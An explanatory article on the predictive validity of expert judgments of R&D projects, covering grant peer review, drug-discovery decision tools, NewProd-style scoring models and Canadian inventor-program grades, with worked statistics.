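# How well expert reviewers predict which R&amp;D projects will succeed

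## What it means to predict a project's success

Research and development (R&D) projects cost money long before anyone knows whether they will work. Companies choosing new products, grant agencies choosing research proposals, drug developers choosing compounds to test in patients and investors choosing start-ups can all fund only a few of many proposals, and they learn the outcomes years later. Most of them ask experts to rate the proposals first. For example, at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, the main review centre handled 39,337 new applications for the agency's standard research grant in 2007 and 2008, and the agency funded 17.4% of them (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015, *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*).

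Predictive validity is how closely judgments made before a project starts correspond to its later outcome. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, from 0 (the scores carry no information about outcomes) to 1 (the scores rank the projects perfectly). Because a correlation only describes ranking, an expert who ranks projects well can still greatly overestimate or underestimate their chances of success.

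### Ranking projects and stating their chances

Discrimination is the ability to rate projects that succeed higher than projects that fail. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the projects to which a calibrated expert gives a 30% chance of success, about 30% succeed. An expert can do well on one and poorly on the other, as an invented example with ten projects shows.

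| Project | Stated chance of success | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | success | 0.0025 |
| B | 90% | failure | 0.8100 |
| C | 85% | success | 0.0225 |
| D | 80% | failure | 0.6400 |
| E | 80% | failure | 0.6400 |
| F | 75% | failure | 0.5625 |
| G | 70% | failure | 0.4900 |
| H | 70% | failure | 0.4900 |
| I | 65% | failure | 0.4225 |
| J | 60% | failure | 0.3600 |

Two of the ten succeed, so the base rate (the share of all comparable projects that succeed) is 20%. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Here there are 2 × 8 = 16 ways to pair a success with a failure. Project A outranks all eight failures and project C outranks seven, so the AUC is 15/16, or 0.94, which is excellent.

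The expert's probabilities are far too high. On average, the expert gave these projects a 77% chance of success, but only 20% succeeded. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The expert's score is 0.44. Forecasting 50% for every project would score 0.25. Forecasting the base rate of 20% for every project would score 0.16, with an AUC of 0.5 because identical forecasts don't rank the projects.

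Now subtract 57 percentage points from each of the expert's estimates. The order stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.94, but the Brier score falls to 0.12, better than the base rate alone achieves. The expert's knowledge was real; the scale was wrong. (In practice nobody knows the right correction until a good number of outcomes are in.)

Which ability matters depends on the decision. A funder with a fixed budget for two projects needs only the ranking, so this expert would be good enough. A company deciding whether any of the ten is worth its cost, or how many products to expect from its pipeline, needs the probabilities. If it relied on this expert's, it would plan for almost eight successes and get two. Choosing projects for their high estimates adds another problem, known as the optimizer's curse. The chosen projects tend to fall short of their estimates on average, even when the estimates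 were unbiased before the choice.

Ten projects are enough to reveal a forecasting error of 57 percentage points, but not smaller errors. If an expert predicts a 30% success rate and the true rate is 20%, a funder would need roughly a hundred outcomes or more to detect the difference. Few R&D organisations collect that many comparable outcomes.

### What a given validity is worth

Suppose a funder scores every proposal and funds the highest scorers. Suppose also that scores and true quality are jointly normal (both bell-shaped, with a straight-line relation between them), with correlation ρ. How good are the funded projects, on average?

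If a funder accepts the top-scoring share p of proposals, their scores average i standard deviations above the mean, where i = z/p and z is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off. For the top 10%, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, z is 0.1755, and i is 1.755. A proposal that scores one standard deviation above average is, on average, only ρ standard deviations above average in quality, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. The funded projects therefore average ρ × i standard deviations above the mean quality of all proposals. Plant and animal breeders use the same formula to forecast the gain from breeding from their best lines. *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* also multiplies by the standard deviation of the trait, which converts the gain into real units. For proposals, that factor is the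 standard deviation of quality, so judging them well gains little if they are all about equally good.

The formula gives ρ a simple meaning: it is the fraction of a perfect judge's gain that the actual judge obtains. Take a funder who accepts one proposal in ten:

| | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality of funded projects (standard deviations above the mean) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 1.755 |
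| Share of funded projects that belong to the truly best tenth | about 13% | about 22% | 100% |
| AUC for picking out the truly best tenth | roughly 0.55 | roughly 0.66 | 1.0 |

A panel with ρ = 0.1 does only slightly better than a lottery, which would fill 10% of the places with projects from the truly best tenth. A panel with ρ = 0.3 still misses most of the best projects, but it achieves three times the gain of the weaker panel for the same money. The weaker panel can't realistically catch up by being more selective, because it would have to accept only about one proposal in five million to reach an average of 0.53.

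*Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar argument about drug research. It uses the term "decision tool" for anything that scores candidate drugs, including laboratory tests, the gut feeling of experienced scientists, the deliberations of management committees and the investment process of venture capital firms. Its numbers come from a model that *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) sets out in detail. In the model, each candidate has a score and a true clinical value, which are again jointly normal. A candidate proceeds if its score is above one threshold, and would work in patients if its true value is above another. The quantity of interest is the hit rate, the share of the chosen candidates that would work.

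In one worked example, one candidate in 1,000 is good enough and the tool passes one in 10,000. Raising the tool's validity from 0.4 to 0.5 then lifts the hit rate from 5% to 10%. To get the same improvement with validity still at 0.4, the company would have to screen about 40 times as many candidates. Validity matters this much because a very high score can come from real quality or from error, and when good candidates are rare, it comes mostly from error. Screening more candidates raises the top score, but much of the increase is also error.

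Scannell and colleagues illustrate this with antibiotics. In the 1930s, Gerhard Domagk found the first sulfa drug by testing what was probably no more than several hundred dyes, partly in infected mice. Around 2000, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 automated screening campaigns against isolated bacterial proteins, each with up to 500,000 compounds, and found nothing worth taking into clinical trials. In the model, the best of 200 compounds chosen with a tool of validity 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of ten million chosen with a tool of validity 0.2. Nobody measured the validity of either method, so the example is consistent with the model but doesn't test it. Scannell and colleagues also discuss other explanations for the different results, including chemical libraries poorly suited to antibiotics and the harder goal of finding a drug that works against many kinds of bacteria.

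The result also applies only where good candidates are rare, under about 10%, and Scannell and colleagues consider it less relevant once drugs are in clinical trials. The pattern changes when selection is looser. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, model a single trial that 39% of candidates pass. Raising the trial's validity from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the chance that a drug which passes will earn a positive return by 18% in relative terms, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 1.5%. The pass rate stays at 39% throughout, so a company that tracks only how many projects pass each stage can't tell whether its decisions are any good.

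Adding judges does not always improve project selection. In Scannell and Bosley's simulations, a second screening step helps most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. It can lower the hit rate if its results mostly match the first step's and predict the final outcome poorly.

### Why validity is hard to measure

A funder that wants to know its own ρ has the scores on file, but outcomes are harder to get, first because most rejected projects don't have any. Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, had review scores for 2,063 applications to one research programme but output for only the 227 that were funded. Drug companies have the same problem, since compounds that fail in the laboratory never reach patients. Nobody can count the good projects that a panel turned down, and without that feedback reviewers have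 little to learn from.

The missing outcomes distort the correlation among the remaining projects, an effect known as range restriction. Suppose the true correlation between score and quality is 0.40, with both measured in standard deviations. Quality is then 0.40 times the score plus a remainder uncorrelated with the score. The remainder's variance is 1 − 0.40², or 0.84.

Now keep only the top fifth by score. The cut-off τ lies 0.842 standard deviations above the mean, and the projects above it have an average score k of 1.400. The variance of the scores that remain is 1 + k(τ − k), a standard result that *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* sets out for breeding. Here it comes to 0.219, so the standard deviation of the scores has dropped from 1 to 0.468. The remainder hasn't shrunk at all. The new correlation is

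0.40 × 0.468 ÷ √(0.40² × 0.219 + 0.84) = 0.187 ÷ 0.935 = 0.20.

Among the funded projects, the correlation between score and quality falls from its true value of 0.40 to 0.20, and the share of the variation in quality that scores account for falls from 16% to 4%. The panel is as good as before, since one extra standard deviation of score, on the original scale, still goes with 0.40 standard deviations of quality. But the funded projects differ so little in score that most of the variation in their quality is unrelated to it. Much of the drop occurs even with mild selection. Keeping the top half cuts the correlation from 0.40 to 0.25, and keeping only the top tenth cuts it to 0.18.

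Lindner and Nakamura cite a case from Robert Thorndike's work on selecting pilots. Scores on his screening test correlated 0.64 with success in pilot training across the full range of applicants, but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores. The formula above gives about 0.34, perhaps because training ends in a pass or a fail, which a bell curve describes poorly. The example is therefore better evidence that the correlation is lower in a selected group than of how much lower it is.

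Statisticians have a formula for recovering the full correlation from the restricted one. Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* lists two conditions for using it. The relation between score and outcome must be a straight line with even scatter around it, and selection must depend on the score alone. The NIH doesn't meet the second condition, because it ranks applications by percentile score, where lower is better, and its institutes then use their own discretion. In Lindner and Nakamura's data, the institutes funded about 95% of applications in the best tenth, 57% of those between the 15th and 20th percentiles, and 3.2% of those between the 35th and 40th. About 15% of all awards went to applications that would not have been funded on scores alone.

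Staff presumably saw merit in the few projects they funded despite poor panel scores. If they were right, those projects were better than their scores suggest, which makes the scores look less informative than they are. Lindner and Nakamura both worked at the NIH centre that manages the reviews, so they had some interest in explaining away weak correlations, but the counts support them on this point.

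Range restriction only partly excuses a score that predicts poorly. The full-range correlation matters to a funder deciding whether to hold reviews at all. But a funder that can pay for ten proposals, and whose panel has already picked the top 20 out of 100, needs to know how well the scores separate those 20, which is what the restricted correlation measures. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) is directly relevant to that decision because it uses only grants at the 20th percentile or better.

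Funding also affects whether a project succeeds. Unfunded projects often produce no results, so comparing accepted with rejected proposals partly measures the effect of the money. Comparisons among funded projects have the same problem if a top score attracts further resources. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives the Matthew effect, the tendency of recognition and resources to flow to those who already have them, as a possible reason why the very best-scored grants do well. If so, reviewers would seem better at predicting success than they are.

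Revision probably has the opposite effect. After review, NIH institutes negotiate with applicants over the weaknesses that reviewers found. Lindner and Nakamura show that approved projects got less money and less time than applicants had proposed. Projects with worse scores were cut more and waited longer between review and award. The outcome therefore comes from a different project than the one the panel scored. Lindner and Nakamura take the changes to be improvements, but their data show only that the projects changed, and a smaller budget can also hurt a project. If the revisions did help, they helped the weakly scored projects most and so hid some of the panel's skill.

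Studies of grant review mostly measure success by counting papers and citations, because those data are available. Lindner and Nakamura object that researchers often cite a paper because it supports their own case, that striking results attract citations whether or not they hold up, and that some studies with more than 1,000 citations have failed to replicate. Such proxies can bias the correlation between review scores and success in either direction. If reviewers and later authors both favor fashionable topics, scores will predict citations better than they predict scientific value. If citations are a noisy measure of value, the correlation shrinks. Suppose citations correlate 0.5 with true quality and their errors are unrelated to the scores. A panel whose scores correlate 0.40 with true quality then shows a correlation of 0.20 with citations across all applications, and about 0.10 if the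 study covers only the top-scoring fifth. A published correlation of 0.10 could therefore come from that panel or from one with almost no ability to predict quality.

Drug developers eventually get more objective outcomes, but until then they judge each stage by the next one. Scannell and Bosley point out that early laboratory scores can agree closely with later animal results even when neither predicts what happens in people, so the early decisions look successful for years. Stroke research is the standard example. Scannell and colleagues quote a 2007 review that counted at least 883 candidate drugs with some evidence of efficacy in animals. Researchers had tested 97 of them in human stroke, and two clearly worked. In published studies of tirilazad, one of the failures, animals had typically received the drug 10 minutes after the stroke began, while patients had waited about five hours.

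Lindner and Nakamura describe a test that would avoid all these problems for grants. A funder would pick projects at random across the whole range of scores, have them run exactly as proposed, and judge the results by something better than citations. As of 2015, they wrote, nobody had done this. The funder would have to pay for many proposals that reviewers thought poor, and forbid anyone to fix them. For laboratory tools, Scannell and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, running them on existing drugs whose effects in people are already known. Human judges are harder to test this way, because an expert who knows how a drug turned out can no longer judge it blind. The best non-experimental evidence comes from settings where projects go ahead regardless of what the experts said about them.

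## Scoring models for choosing new-product projects

Management researchers have long tried to make companies' choice of new products more systematic, often with scoring models. A scoring model combines reviewers' ratings of a project on several criteria into one score. Mottley and Newton, who both worked at the drug company Pfizer, published an early one in *The Selection of Projects for Industrial Research* (1959). They wrote for research managers whose staff proposed problems faster than the company could pay to investigate them.

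### Adding up ratings or rejecting for one flaw

Clarke (1974) describes scoring models in *Decision-Making in Technologically Based Organizations*, a literature review for the Canadian government. The model's builder picks a few criteria that seem critical to success, such as development cost, time to completion, chance of technical success and market size. Reviewers then rate every project on each criterion, for example from 0 to 10.

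A rating of 7 means little unless reviewers agree on what a 7 is. Anchored scales therefore attach written descriptions to points on the scale. *Determining a project's probability of success* (Davis, 2001) presents a set of these scales developed by a committee of the Industrial Research Institute, an association of companies with research laboratories. The committee designed them to combine several people's views of a project's chances of technical success.

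The builder also gives each criterion a weight, either by judgment or by fitting the weights to past projects. The score is the weighted sum of the ratings,

S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where r is a rating and w its weight. The company funds every project above a cut-off, or works down the list until the money runs out.

In a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. A fatal-flaw rule sets a minimum for each criterion and rejects any project that misses one, however well it scores on the others. In this invented example, a company can afford only one of two projects.

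| Criterion | Weight | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage over rival products | 0.3 | 9 | 6 |
| Customer need | 0.3 | 9 | 7 |
| Technical feasibility | 0.2 | 8 | 6 |
| Company's ability to make and sell it | 0.2 | 2 | 7 |
| Weighted sum | | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Lowest rating | | 2 | 6 |

The company picks A if it uses the weighted sum. If it requires at least 4 on every criterion, it rejects A and picks B. Multiplying the four ratings also favours B, by 1,764 to 1,296, because one very low rating greatly reduces the result.

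Whether to add up the ratings or set minimums depends on whether a project's strengths can compensate for its weaknesses. If the company could hire another firm to make and sell project A, the low rating only means an extra cost, and adding up the ratings is about right. But if the company has no way to get the product to customers, their need for it won't make up for that. *Behavioral Reasons for New Product Failure* (Markovitch, Steckel and colleagues, 2014) concludes from earlier research that failure on a single factor "can often prove decisive", which favours setting minimums.

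But reviewers make mistakes, so each added minimum raises the chance of rejecting a good project. Suppose a good project has a 5% chance of an undeserved failing rating on each of 13 criteria, and the errors are independent. It passes all 13 with probability 0.95¹³, or 51%, so the company would reject almost half of its good projects. A fatal-flaw rule is therefore safest with few criteria and low minimums.

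Clarke reports a comparison by Moore and Baker of ways to build a scoring model. When reviewers had at least seven rating levels and the model added the ratings instead of multiplying them, its rankings correlated positively with those of economic models and more complex optimisation models. These methods could agree and still be wrong about which products will sell. Evidence of their accuracy was scarce because companies rarely used the models. Clarke cites a 1969 literature review in which William Souder found that only 14 of the 41 project-selection models he examined had ever been used in practice.

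### From SAPPHO to NewProd

One way to choose the criteria is to compare products that succeeded with products that failed. Project SAPPHO, a British study from around 1970, did this in two industries, pairing each successful innovation with a failure aimed at the same market. According to Clarke, the study found that successful innovators gave much more attention to marketing and understood their users' needs much better.

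Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor, turned this kind of comparison into a formula. His Project NewProd gathered ratings of 195 new products, about half of them successes, on the questions companies usually ask when screening ideas. Many of the questions overlapped, so Cooper reduced the answers to 13 underlying dimensions. He then fitted a multiple regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce the known outcomes from the ratings. He checked the result with a split-half test, fitting the weights on one half of the projects and testing them on the other. The model classified 84% of the projects correctly.

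Cooper's *Selecting Winning New Product Projects* then offered NewProd to companies as a screening tool and explained how managers could build their own version. *The NewProd System* (Cooper, 1992) reported accuracy between 73% and 84% in validations from North America and Europe.

Bronnenberg and colleagues doubted the model on theoretical grounds and tested it on Dutch products in *A Dutch test with the NewProd-Model* (1988). They chose 19 products already on the market, nine clear successes and ten clear failures. NewProd classified 16 correctly, again 84%. With so few products, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 62% to 94%. Bronnenberg and colleagues concluded that companies could rely on the predictions only in clear-cut cases.

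Their main objection was that an additive score can't account for a single factor that might make a product fail on its own. When they added a minimum for each factor, the model got 18 of the 19 products right. But they added the minimums after seeing the additive score get three of the same 19 wrong. A minimum can only change a predicted success to a predicted failure, so if the overall cut-off stayed the same, at least two of those three errors were failed products that had scored too high. With a separate minimum for every factor, it isn't hard to catch two failures that are already known.

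Bronnenberg and colleagues had also begun a much better test by scoring nine projects that had not yet reached the market. They planned to compare the predictions with the results, but their 1988 paper appeared before those results were in.

### How far to trust the 84%

The people who rated the original NewProd products and the 19 Dutch ones may have known how each turned out. Someone who has watched a product fail may well remember its fit with customers' needs as worse than it looked at the start. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in experiments in 1975, showing that people who know the outcome of an event overestimate how predictable it was. A split-half test can't detect this bias because it is present in both halves. It may also have affected the SAPPHO findings, since it is easy to say that the makers of a product that sold well understood their users.

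The bias would not have to be very large to produce the published accuracy. Suppose the ratings have no predictive value, and knowing the outcome simply raises the ratings of successes and lowers those of failures. Suppose also that the 13 dimensions are uncorrelated and equally weighted, each with a standard deviation of 2 points on a 10-point scale. If successes average 1.1 points more than failures on each dimension, the two groups' average total scores differ by two standard deviations, and a cut-off halfway between them classifies 84% of products correctly. The actual bias is unknown, and some of NewProd's accuracy may well be genuine. The only way to find out is to collect ratings before the outcomes are known, as Canada's Inventor's Assistance Program did with its 37-criterion evaluations.

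The share of successes among the products being screened also matters. Half of the products in the research samples were successes, but a company screening early ideas sees far fewer. *Project NewProd* (Cooper, 1980) estimates that of every 58 ideas, two reach the market and one succeeds, while 59.4% of the products that companies develop succeed. *New Products*, a chapter in a handbook on product development, puts the success rate for product concepts between one in seven and one in ten. The table below applies NewProd's reported accuracy at each of these stages, assuming that the model is equally accurate for successes and failures.

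| Where the company uses the model | Base rate of success | Success rate of approved projects, at 84% accuracy | Success rate of approved projects, at 73% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products in development | 59% | 88% | 80% |
| Half-and-half research sample | 50% | 84% | 73% |
| Concepts | 1 in 8 | 43% | 28% |
| Raw ideas | 1 in 58 | 8% | 5% |

At the concept stage, NewProd would be valuable because it would more than triple the success rate of approved projects, from 12.5% to 43%. Its overall accuracy would be 84%, lower than the 87.5% a manager would get by rejecting every project, but that manager would have no new products. The 43% figure is probably optimistic, because the Dutch sample left out middling products, which are harder to classify, and contained only products that had survived their companies' own screening. Reviewers also know much less about a project at the idea stage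 than after its launch.

Cooper's article *Predicting New Product Success with AI*, on the website of the consultancy he co-founded, which sells his methods, says that about 80% of decisions to go ahead with a new product turn out wrong. It also says, mistakenly, that a coin toss would do better. A coin toss approves half of the proposals at random, so the approved projects would succeed at the same rate as proposals overall. If one concept in eight succeeds, that base rate is 12.5%, and managers whose picks succeed 20% of the time do better than a coin toss.

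It is also unclear how well weights fitted to one set of products work for others. Balachandra and Friar's 1997 review, *Factors for Success in R&D Projects and New Product Innovation*, found that studies disagreed about which factors mattered, how much, and sometimes whether they helped or hurt. They argued that the important factors depend on the market, the technology and how novel the innovation is. Researchers also start from different lists of factors. For example, *A Model of New Product Development*, based on a four-year study of more than 330 electronics products, concentrates on a company's internal units and the communication channels between them. The Dutch result is some evidence that NewProd's weights work for other products, but 19 products are too few to settle the question.

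*A New AI Model Shows Promise in Predicting New Product Success* (Cooper, 2025) introduces AI-PRISM, a scoring model that uses a language model instead of human raters. The AI search service Perplexity Pro drew up AI-PRISM's seven factors and 20 sub-factors from published research. Perplexity reads a project's business case, searches the web for missing information, scores the project and gives a probability of commercial success.

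Cooper tried AI-PRISM on 13 projects and compared its predictions with those of a second AI model, DeepSeek, for the same projects. The two sets agreed almost perfectly (R² of 96.8%), which Cooper takes as apparent validation. This agreement shows that the models are consistent with each other, but they could easily share the same errors, because both were given the same project descriptions and were probably trained on much of the same published advice. Cooper didn't compare the predictions with outcomes, which he considers impractical because results can take five years or more and some projects never launch.

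Groups of five to eight managers had scored the same projects earlier, and their scores agreed much less with the two AI models (R² of 28% and 32%). Cooper concludes that the managers were less valid judges, but without project outcomes we can't tell whether the managers or the AI models were more accurate. He also notes that the managers' scores for a project varied more, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points against 5.7 for repeated AI runs. But companies can average their managers' scores, and if the managers' errors are independent, the average of five to eight scores has a standard error of only 6 to 8 points. Cooper also says that repeated AI runs are artificially alike because they draw on almost the same sources.

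### What managers predicted in advance

A company can rule out hindsight bias by recording its estimates before it funds a project. Meadows and Marquis (1968), in *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects*, used such records for 144 completed projects at five industrial laboratories. Staff had written the estimates on forms when each project first got funding. Accounting records supplied the actual costs, and project leaders reported whether the project had succeeded.

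Two of the laboratories had estimated probabilities of success. For one, in a chemical company, Meadows and Marquis grouped the projects by their estimated chance of technical success and calculated the share of each group that succeeded. They drew a range around each share with a 50% chance of containing the true success rate, so accurate forecasts should have fallen inside about half of the ranges. They did the same for commercial success. Neither set of probabilities usefully separated the more successful projects from the less successful.

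This is fairly weak evidence that the staff could not predict which projects would succeed. The commercial test covered only 20 products, and a product counted as a success if it brought in any sales at all. Every project had won funding, so range restriction could have hidden some skill.

Mansfield and Brandenburg (1966) had earlier studied the other laboratory, which belonged to an equipment manufacturer, in *The Allocation, Characteristics, and Outcome of the Firm's Research and Development Portfolio*. They found that projects with higher estimated chances of success succeeded more often, but they judged the relationship "too weak to permit very accurate predictions". Results from the two laboratories suggest that managers' advance estimates contained a little information about which projects would succeed.

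Cost forecasts were somewhat better. The most accurate estimates of total project cost, from the same chemical laboratory, explained 25% of the variance in actual costs (a correlation of 0.5). At a second chemical company, 38% of projects stayed within their estimates, while a quarter cost more than 2.4 times as much as forecast. Meadows and Marquis suggest using such records to correct new forecasts. For a similar project estimated at $10,000, the manager would allow a 25% chance that it will cost more than $24,000. This improves calibration but doesn't help identify which projects will run far over their estimates.

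The source of an idea did help with that. At the second chemical company, projects suggested by customers cost 27% more than forecast, against 102% for ideas from the marketing department and 120% for ideas from the laboratory. The customers' projects were also much more likely to succeed commercially. Meadows and Marquis think that customers mostly asked for modifications to existing products, while laboratory staff proposed harder technical problems. If so, a company that always favored customers' ideas would end up with safe projects and few major advances.

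Managers' probability estimates did better in an experiment at the chemical company Monsanto. Souder (1969), in *The validity of subjective probability of success forecasts by R&D project managers*, polled managers repeatedly and found that changes in their forecasts over time predicted the eventual success or failure of certain types of project. This is compatible with the results from the other laboratories, because managers who update their forecasts during a project can learn from its progress. Souder's result is therefore better evidence that they can spot a failing project early than that they can choose a good one at the start. Even that warning may come late in some laboratories, as Clarke cites a study of two others in which estimates were slow to converge on the final values.

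Forecasts can also change the outcomes they are meant to predict. Clarke notes that people may work harder on a project they expect to succeed and give up on one they expect to fail, which would make their forecasts look better than they were. Optimism can have the opposite effect. Markovitch and colleagues had 330 graduate students in India run simulated companies, and the overconfident ones were more likely to fall short of their sales forecasts because they set higher prices, which reduced demand.

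## Forecasts and outcomes at the Canadian Inventor's Assistance Program

NewProd's accuracy figures came from people who may have known how the products turned out. The Inventor's Assistance Program, launched in 1976 by the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, avoided that problem because its analysts graded inventors' ideas for new products before they reached the market and kept the grades on file. Åstebro and Koehler (2007) compared these grades with later outcomes in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success of New Product Ideas*. The program didn't fund inventors, and they could continue despite a bad grade. Outcomes are therefore available for ideas the analysts disliked too, so range restriction is much less of a concern than in grant review.

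### How the analysts graded an idea

An inventor paid a fee (about US$185 in 1995) and filled in a questionnaire, attaching any sketches, patent applications and test reports. By then the average inventor had spent about C$6,600 on the idea. An analyst, usually an engineer, searched databases for relevant information and pulled a few similar ideas from the centre's library of past reviews. Analysts avoided talking to the inventors to stay detached.

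The analyst then rated the idea on 37 criteria, giving an A for very good, a B for moderate or a C for a critical flaw. *Predictors of the Survival of Innovations* (Åstebro and Michela, 2005) traces the list to research from the early 1970s. The criteria include technical soundness, tooling costs, legality and how easily customers could learn to use the product.

The analyst chose an overall grade from A to E by intuition, without a formula to combine the 37 ratings, and then presented the case at a meeting. Colleagues criticised it, and the group agreed on a final grade. An A was a recommendation to develop the invention. A B meant that the inventor could go ahead but needed more data, and a C meant that a limited effort with modest returns was acceptable. A D was advice against further development, and an E was strong advice to stop. The whole evaluation took five to seven hours of work,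 sometimes spread over several weeks. The inventor received a report of 20 to 25 pages, according to a brochure that the centre published under the name Canadian Industrial Innovation Centre.

### What became of the ideas

Researchers traced the outcomes by telephone, reaching a random sample of 1,465 inventors who had used the program between 1976 and 1993. Of these, 1,091 gave usable answers. Interviewers asked whether the inventor had ever started to sell the invention or a later version of it, and asked further questions if the answer was yes. Because the program changed its criteria and scales in July 1989, Åstebro and Koehler used only the 559 ideas from then until 1993. A second survey, with a response rate of about 61%, gave them complete data on 465 ideas from 1994 to 2001.

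The table shows how many ideas reached the market. The counts of successes follow from the published percentages.

| Overall grade | Ideas, 1989–93 | Reached the market | Share | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 20 | 71% | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 38 | 9 | 24% | 36 | 6 | 17% |
| C | 82 | 16 | 20% | 38 | 8 | 21% |
| D | 341 | 14 | 4% | 383 | 26 | 7% |
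| E | 70 | 1 | 1% | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 559 | 60 | 11% | 465 | 40 | 9% |

Any sales revenue counted as success, which is a lenient standard. Of the 1,091 inventions in the first survey, 75 reached the market, and Åstebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, found that 60% of those 75 lost money. The number of successes also differs somewhat between papers, since Åstebro and Michela give 50 out of 561 for 1989–93. The inventions were mostly small. In Åstebro and Michela's sample, 47% were consumer products and only 6% were high technology, so the results may not apply to laboratory research.

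### How well the grades ranked ideas in 1989–93

The grades ranked the first group of ideas well. For the AUC, the table gives 60 × 499 = 29,940 pairs of a success and a failure, and a tie counts as half. A success graded A outranks the 491 failures with lower grades and ties with the eight A failures, so it scores 491 + 4, or 495. Doing the same for the other grades gives

(20 × 495 + 9 × 476.5 + 16 × 429 + 14 × 232.5 + 1 × 34.5) ÷ 29,940 = 0.813,

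which matches the figure that Åstebro and Koehler report. Most of the separation came at the two ends of the scale. The analysts could pick out a small group of very promising ideas and a large group of poor ones, but B ideas did barely better than C ideas.

Åstebro and Koehler also calculated a simple accuracy rate. They treated grades A to C as predictions that an idea would reach the market and D and E as predictions that it wouldn't. The analysts were right about 441 of the 559 ideas, or 78.9%. Calling every idea a failure would have been right 89.3% of the time. Calling 60 ideas chosen at random successes and the rest failures would have been right 80.7% of the time.

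As with new-product concepts, rejecting every idea scores well only because most ideas fail. It would also miss all 60 successes and give inventors no reason to pay for the program's advice. The analysts approved 148 ideas, of which 45 (30%) reached the market, almost three times the base rate. They missed the other 15 successes.

The analysts approved 45 ideas that succeeded and 103 that failed. This was better than rejecting every idea if missing a success costs more than about 2.3 times as much as encouraging a failure. That seems likely, at least for the best ideas, since six of the 75 inventions in Åstebro's study earned returns above 1,400%. Åstebro and Gerchak (2001), in *Profitable Advice*, estimated that under plausible conditions the program's information was worth more to an inventor than the fee, and more than the program's cost to society.

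### The weaker results of 1994–2001

Only 14 of the 40 successes in the second sample, or 35%, had received grades A to C, compared with 75% in the first. Åstebro and Koehler still describe the later forecasts as accurate, because 81.1% of them were right, slightly more than in the first sample. But predicting that every idea would fail would have been right 91.4% of the time. Accuracy rose because the analysts approved a smaller share of the ideas, and most ideas fail.

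Åstebro and Koehler don't give an AUC for these years. The same arithmetic as before, applied to their table, gives

(6 × 408 + 8 × 378 + 26 × 184.5) ÷ (40 × 425) = 0.604.

This figure is closer to guessing than to the earlier 0.813. It is imprecise because there were only 40 successes, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.53 to 0.68. But the drop from 0.813 is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Overfitting can't explain it either, because nobody had tuned the analysts' grades to the earlier outcomes.

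This is partly because the analysts almost stopped using the ends of the scale. They gave 28 A grades in the first sample and two in the second, while E grades fell from 70 to six. In the second sample, 82% of ideas got a D, so when a success was paired with a failure, the two had the same grade 57% of the time, against 20% in the first sample. The A grades had also been the most informative. Without the 28 A ideas, the AUC for 1989–93 would have been about 0.74.

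Coarser grading is only part of the explanation. When the analysts gave a success and a failure different grades, the success got the better grade 89% of the time in the first sample but 74% in the second.

At the earlier rate, about 16 of the D ideas would have reached the market, but 26 did. This suggests that the analysts were giving a D to some ideas they would once have graded higher. Fewer outstanding ideas may also have been coming in, but that alone should not have made D ideas more likely to reach the market.

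It is unclear why the analysts became stricter. They may have learned how few ideas succeed. The program first saw figures on this in 1997, and in *Commercializing Inventions*, Cummer (1998), then the centre's chief executive, reported on a University of Waterloo study of the program. An analyst who learns that nine ideas in ten fail may well hesitate to give an A. That would be a mistake, because analysts can account for a low base rate by attaching lower probabilities to the grades while still using them to separate good ideas from bad ones. The timing only partly fits this explanation, because the second sample begins three years before the program saw the figures. A breakdown by year would help to settle this, but Åstebro and Koehler don't provide one.

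### What rule the analysts followed

The analysts combined the ratings by intuition, but their grades were quite predictable. Åstebro and Koehler fitted what psychologists call a bootstrap model, a regression that predicts the expert's verdict (not the outcome) from the expert's own ratings. They excluded three criteria that had too many missing ratings. Using ten of the other 34 criteria, the model correctly predicted whether the analysts had graded an idea A to C or D to E for 503 of the 559 ideas in the first sample.

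The analysts and the bootstrap model disagreed on 56 ideas, with the analysts approving 26 that the model rejected and rejecting 30 that it approved. About one in ten of each group reached the market, close to the base rate, so the analysts' intuitive departures from their usual rule seem to have been random. These departures made little difference to accuracy, as the analysts got 78.9% of the outcomes right and the model 78.2%. This near-tie is unusual, since in five earlier comparisons that the psychologist Robyn Dawes collected in 1979, bootstrap models improved on the experts they imitated by 23% on average.

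Åstebro and Koehler then fitted a second model directly to the outcomes, to see how much information the ratings contained. It used only four criteria (profitability, development risk, performance relative to the alternatives, and legal protection such as patents) and reached an AUC of 0.815, practically the same as the analysts' 0.813. Using more of the ratings didn't help. A model with all 34 criteria, fitted to the ideas of 1989–92, had an AUC of 0.851 on those years but was right about only 71.9% of the ideas from 1993. A four-criterion model fitted to the same years got 82.6% of the 1993 ideas right, and the analysts got 83.8%.

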